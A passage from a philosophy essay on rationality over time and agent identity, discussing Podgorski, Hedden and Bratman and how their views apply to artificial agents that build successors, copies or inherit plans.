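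Podgorski proposes that these rules govern processes, such as reasoning, in which one mental state causes another. This explains why only the argument is rational when a careful argument and a series of lightning strikes would leave someone with the same beliefs. It also explains, without settling who is identical with whom, why the rules apply to some sequences of moments and not others. A defender of Hedden can reply that a process of reasoning is good only because it tends to produce beliefs that fit the evidence at each moment. If so, the rules exist but rest on more basic rules about single moments.

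Whether or not Podgorski's view is right, it doesn't favour staying put over building a successor. An agent in America could begin a proof, send its notes to China, and have a successor finish the proof there. The work on the first computer would causally affect the work on the second, and the two halves could still form one piece of reasoning.

Michael Bratman's account of planning raises a different difficulty, because it distinguishes managing one's later conduct from governing it. Bratman argues that people are planning agents, who form intentions about the future and rely on them in making further decisions. When Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, he manages his response to the sirens but doesn't govern it, because the ropes leave him no choice. Someone who plans in the ordinary way expects that carrying out the plan will be rational when the time comes. By this standard, sending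 the machine that can only pick up one box is like tying oneself to the mast. A successor that took one box because it accepted the reasons for the plan would be closer to self-government.

Plans seem to need some stability. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* considers a student who wants a degree but keeps changing her major for no particular reason. Her choice on any given day fits her wish for a degree, so it is hard to explain on the time-slice view what is wrong with her. The reviewer suggests that she may lack decisiveness, not rationality. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one real requirement over time, that agents fill in the details of their partial plans. On this view, an agent that had decided to put something in China by spring, but not yet what, would be required to decide what.

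Others think that momentary reasons can keep intentions stable. Ferrero (2014) explains that if someone keeps the same view of what their strongest reasons are, the pressure to intend what those reasons favour will operate at each moment and produce a stable intention without a separate rule. Doody argues that an apparent rule over time can come from something people now care about, and can't help caring about because they are social creatures. An artificial agent might not care about it, and then the rule would not apply to that agent unless its designer had supplied a substitute.

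If a plan binds only the agent that made it, Bratman's view makes it hard to treat persistence and succession alike. We would have to know whether a successor was the same agent before we could say whether it ought to carry out its builder's plan. But a builder that wants its plan carried out can, without settling that question, give the successor the goal of completing the plan or a disposition to keep inherited plans unless circumstances change.

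### A criterion for each purpose

Predicting a successor requires knowing its policy, at least for the situations it will meet. Its code or a well-designed set of tests may help us work this out. To tell whether the successor will keep pursuing the builder's goal, we need to look at its utility function and check what any "me" in it refers to. Whether its choices will match the builder's on a particular problem depends on whether the two do the same calculation there.

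Using a criterion to answer the wrong question can lead to mistakes. The psychological twins do the same calculation, but their matching choices don't show that they share a goal. Each wants the money for herself, and either would take the $1,001,000 for defecting alone if she could. A shared goal doesn't guarantee matching choices either, because two agents that both want a town to stay dry may have such different programs that neither can count on the other to pull the matching lever.

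A builder can have reason to trust a successor that isn't the same agent. It has reason to trust the crude agent with 100 events because it expects that agent to handle about 60 of them, and this estimate would be just as good if a stranger had built the agent. An exact copy of an unreliable agent would deserve no more trust than the original.

The main argument for a single criterion is that some rules seem to need one. A rule against contradictory beliefs applies to one agent, not to two who disagree, so we have to know how many agents there are. Hedden, in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, rejects several ways of counting the agents at a given time and proposes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. This would let us count each of the copies in America and China as an agent and also count the pair as one. If one copy thinks the harvest is in the north and the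 other thinks it is in the south, the pair is inconsistent even if each copy is consistent, which matters if they have to send one set of instructions to the sluices.
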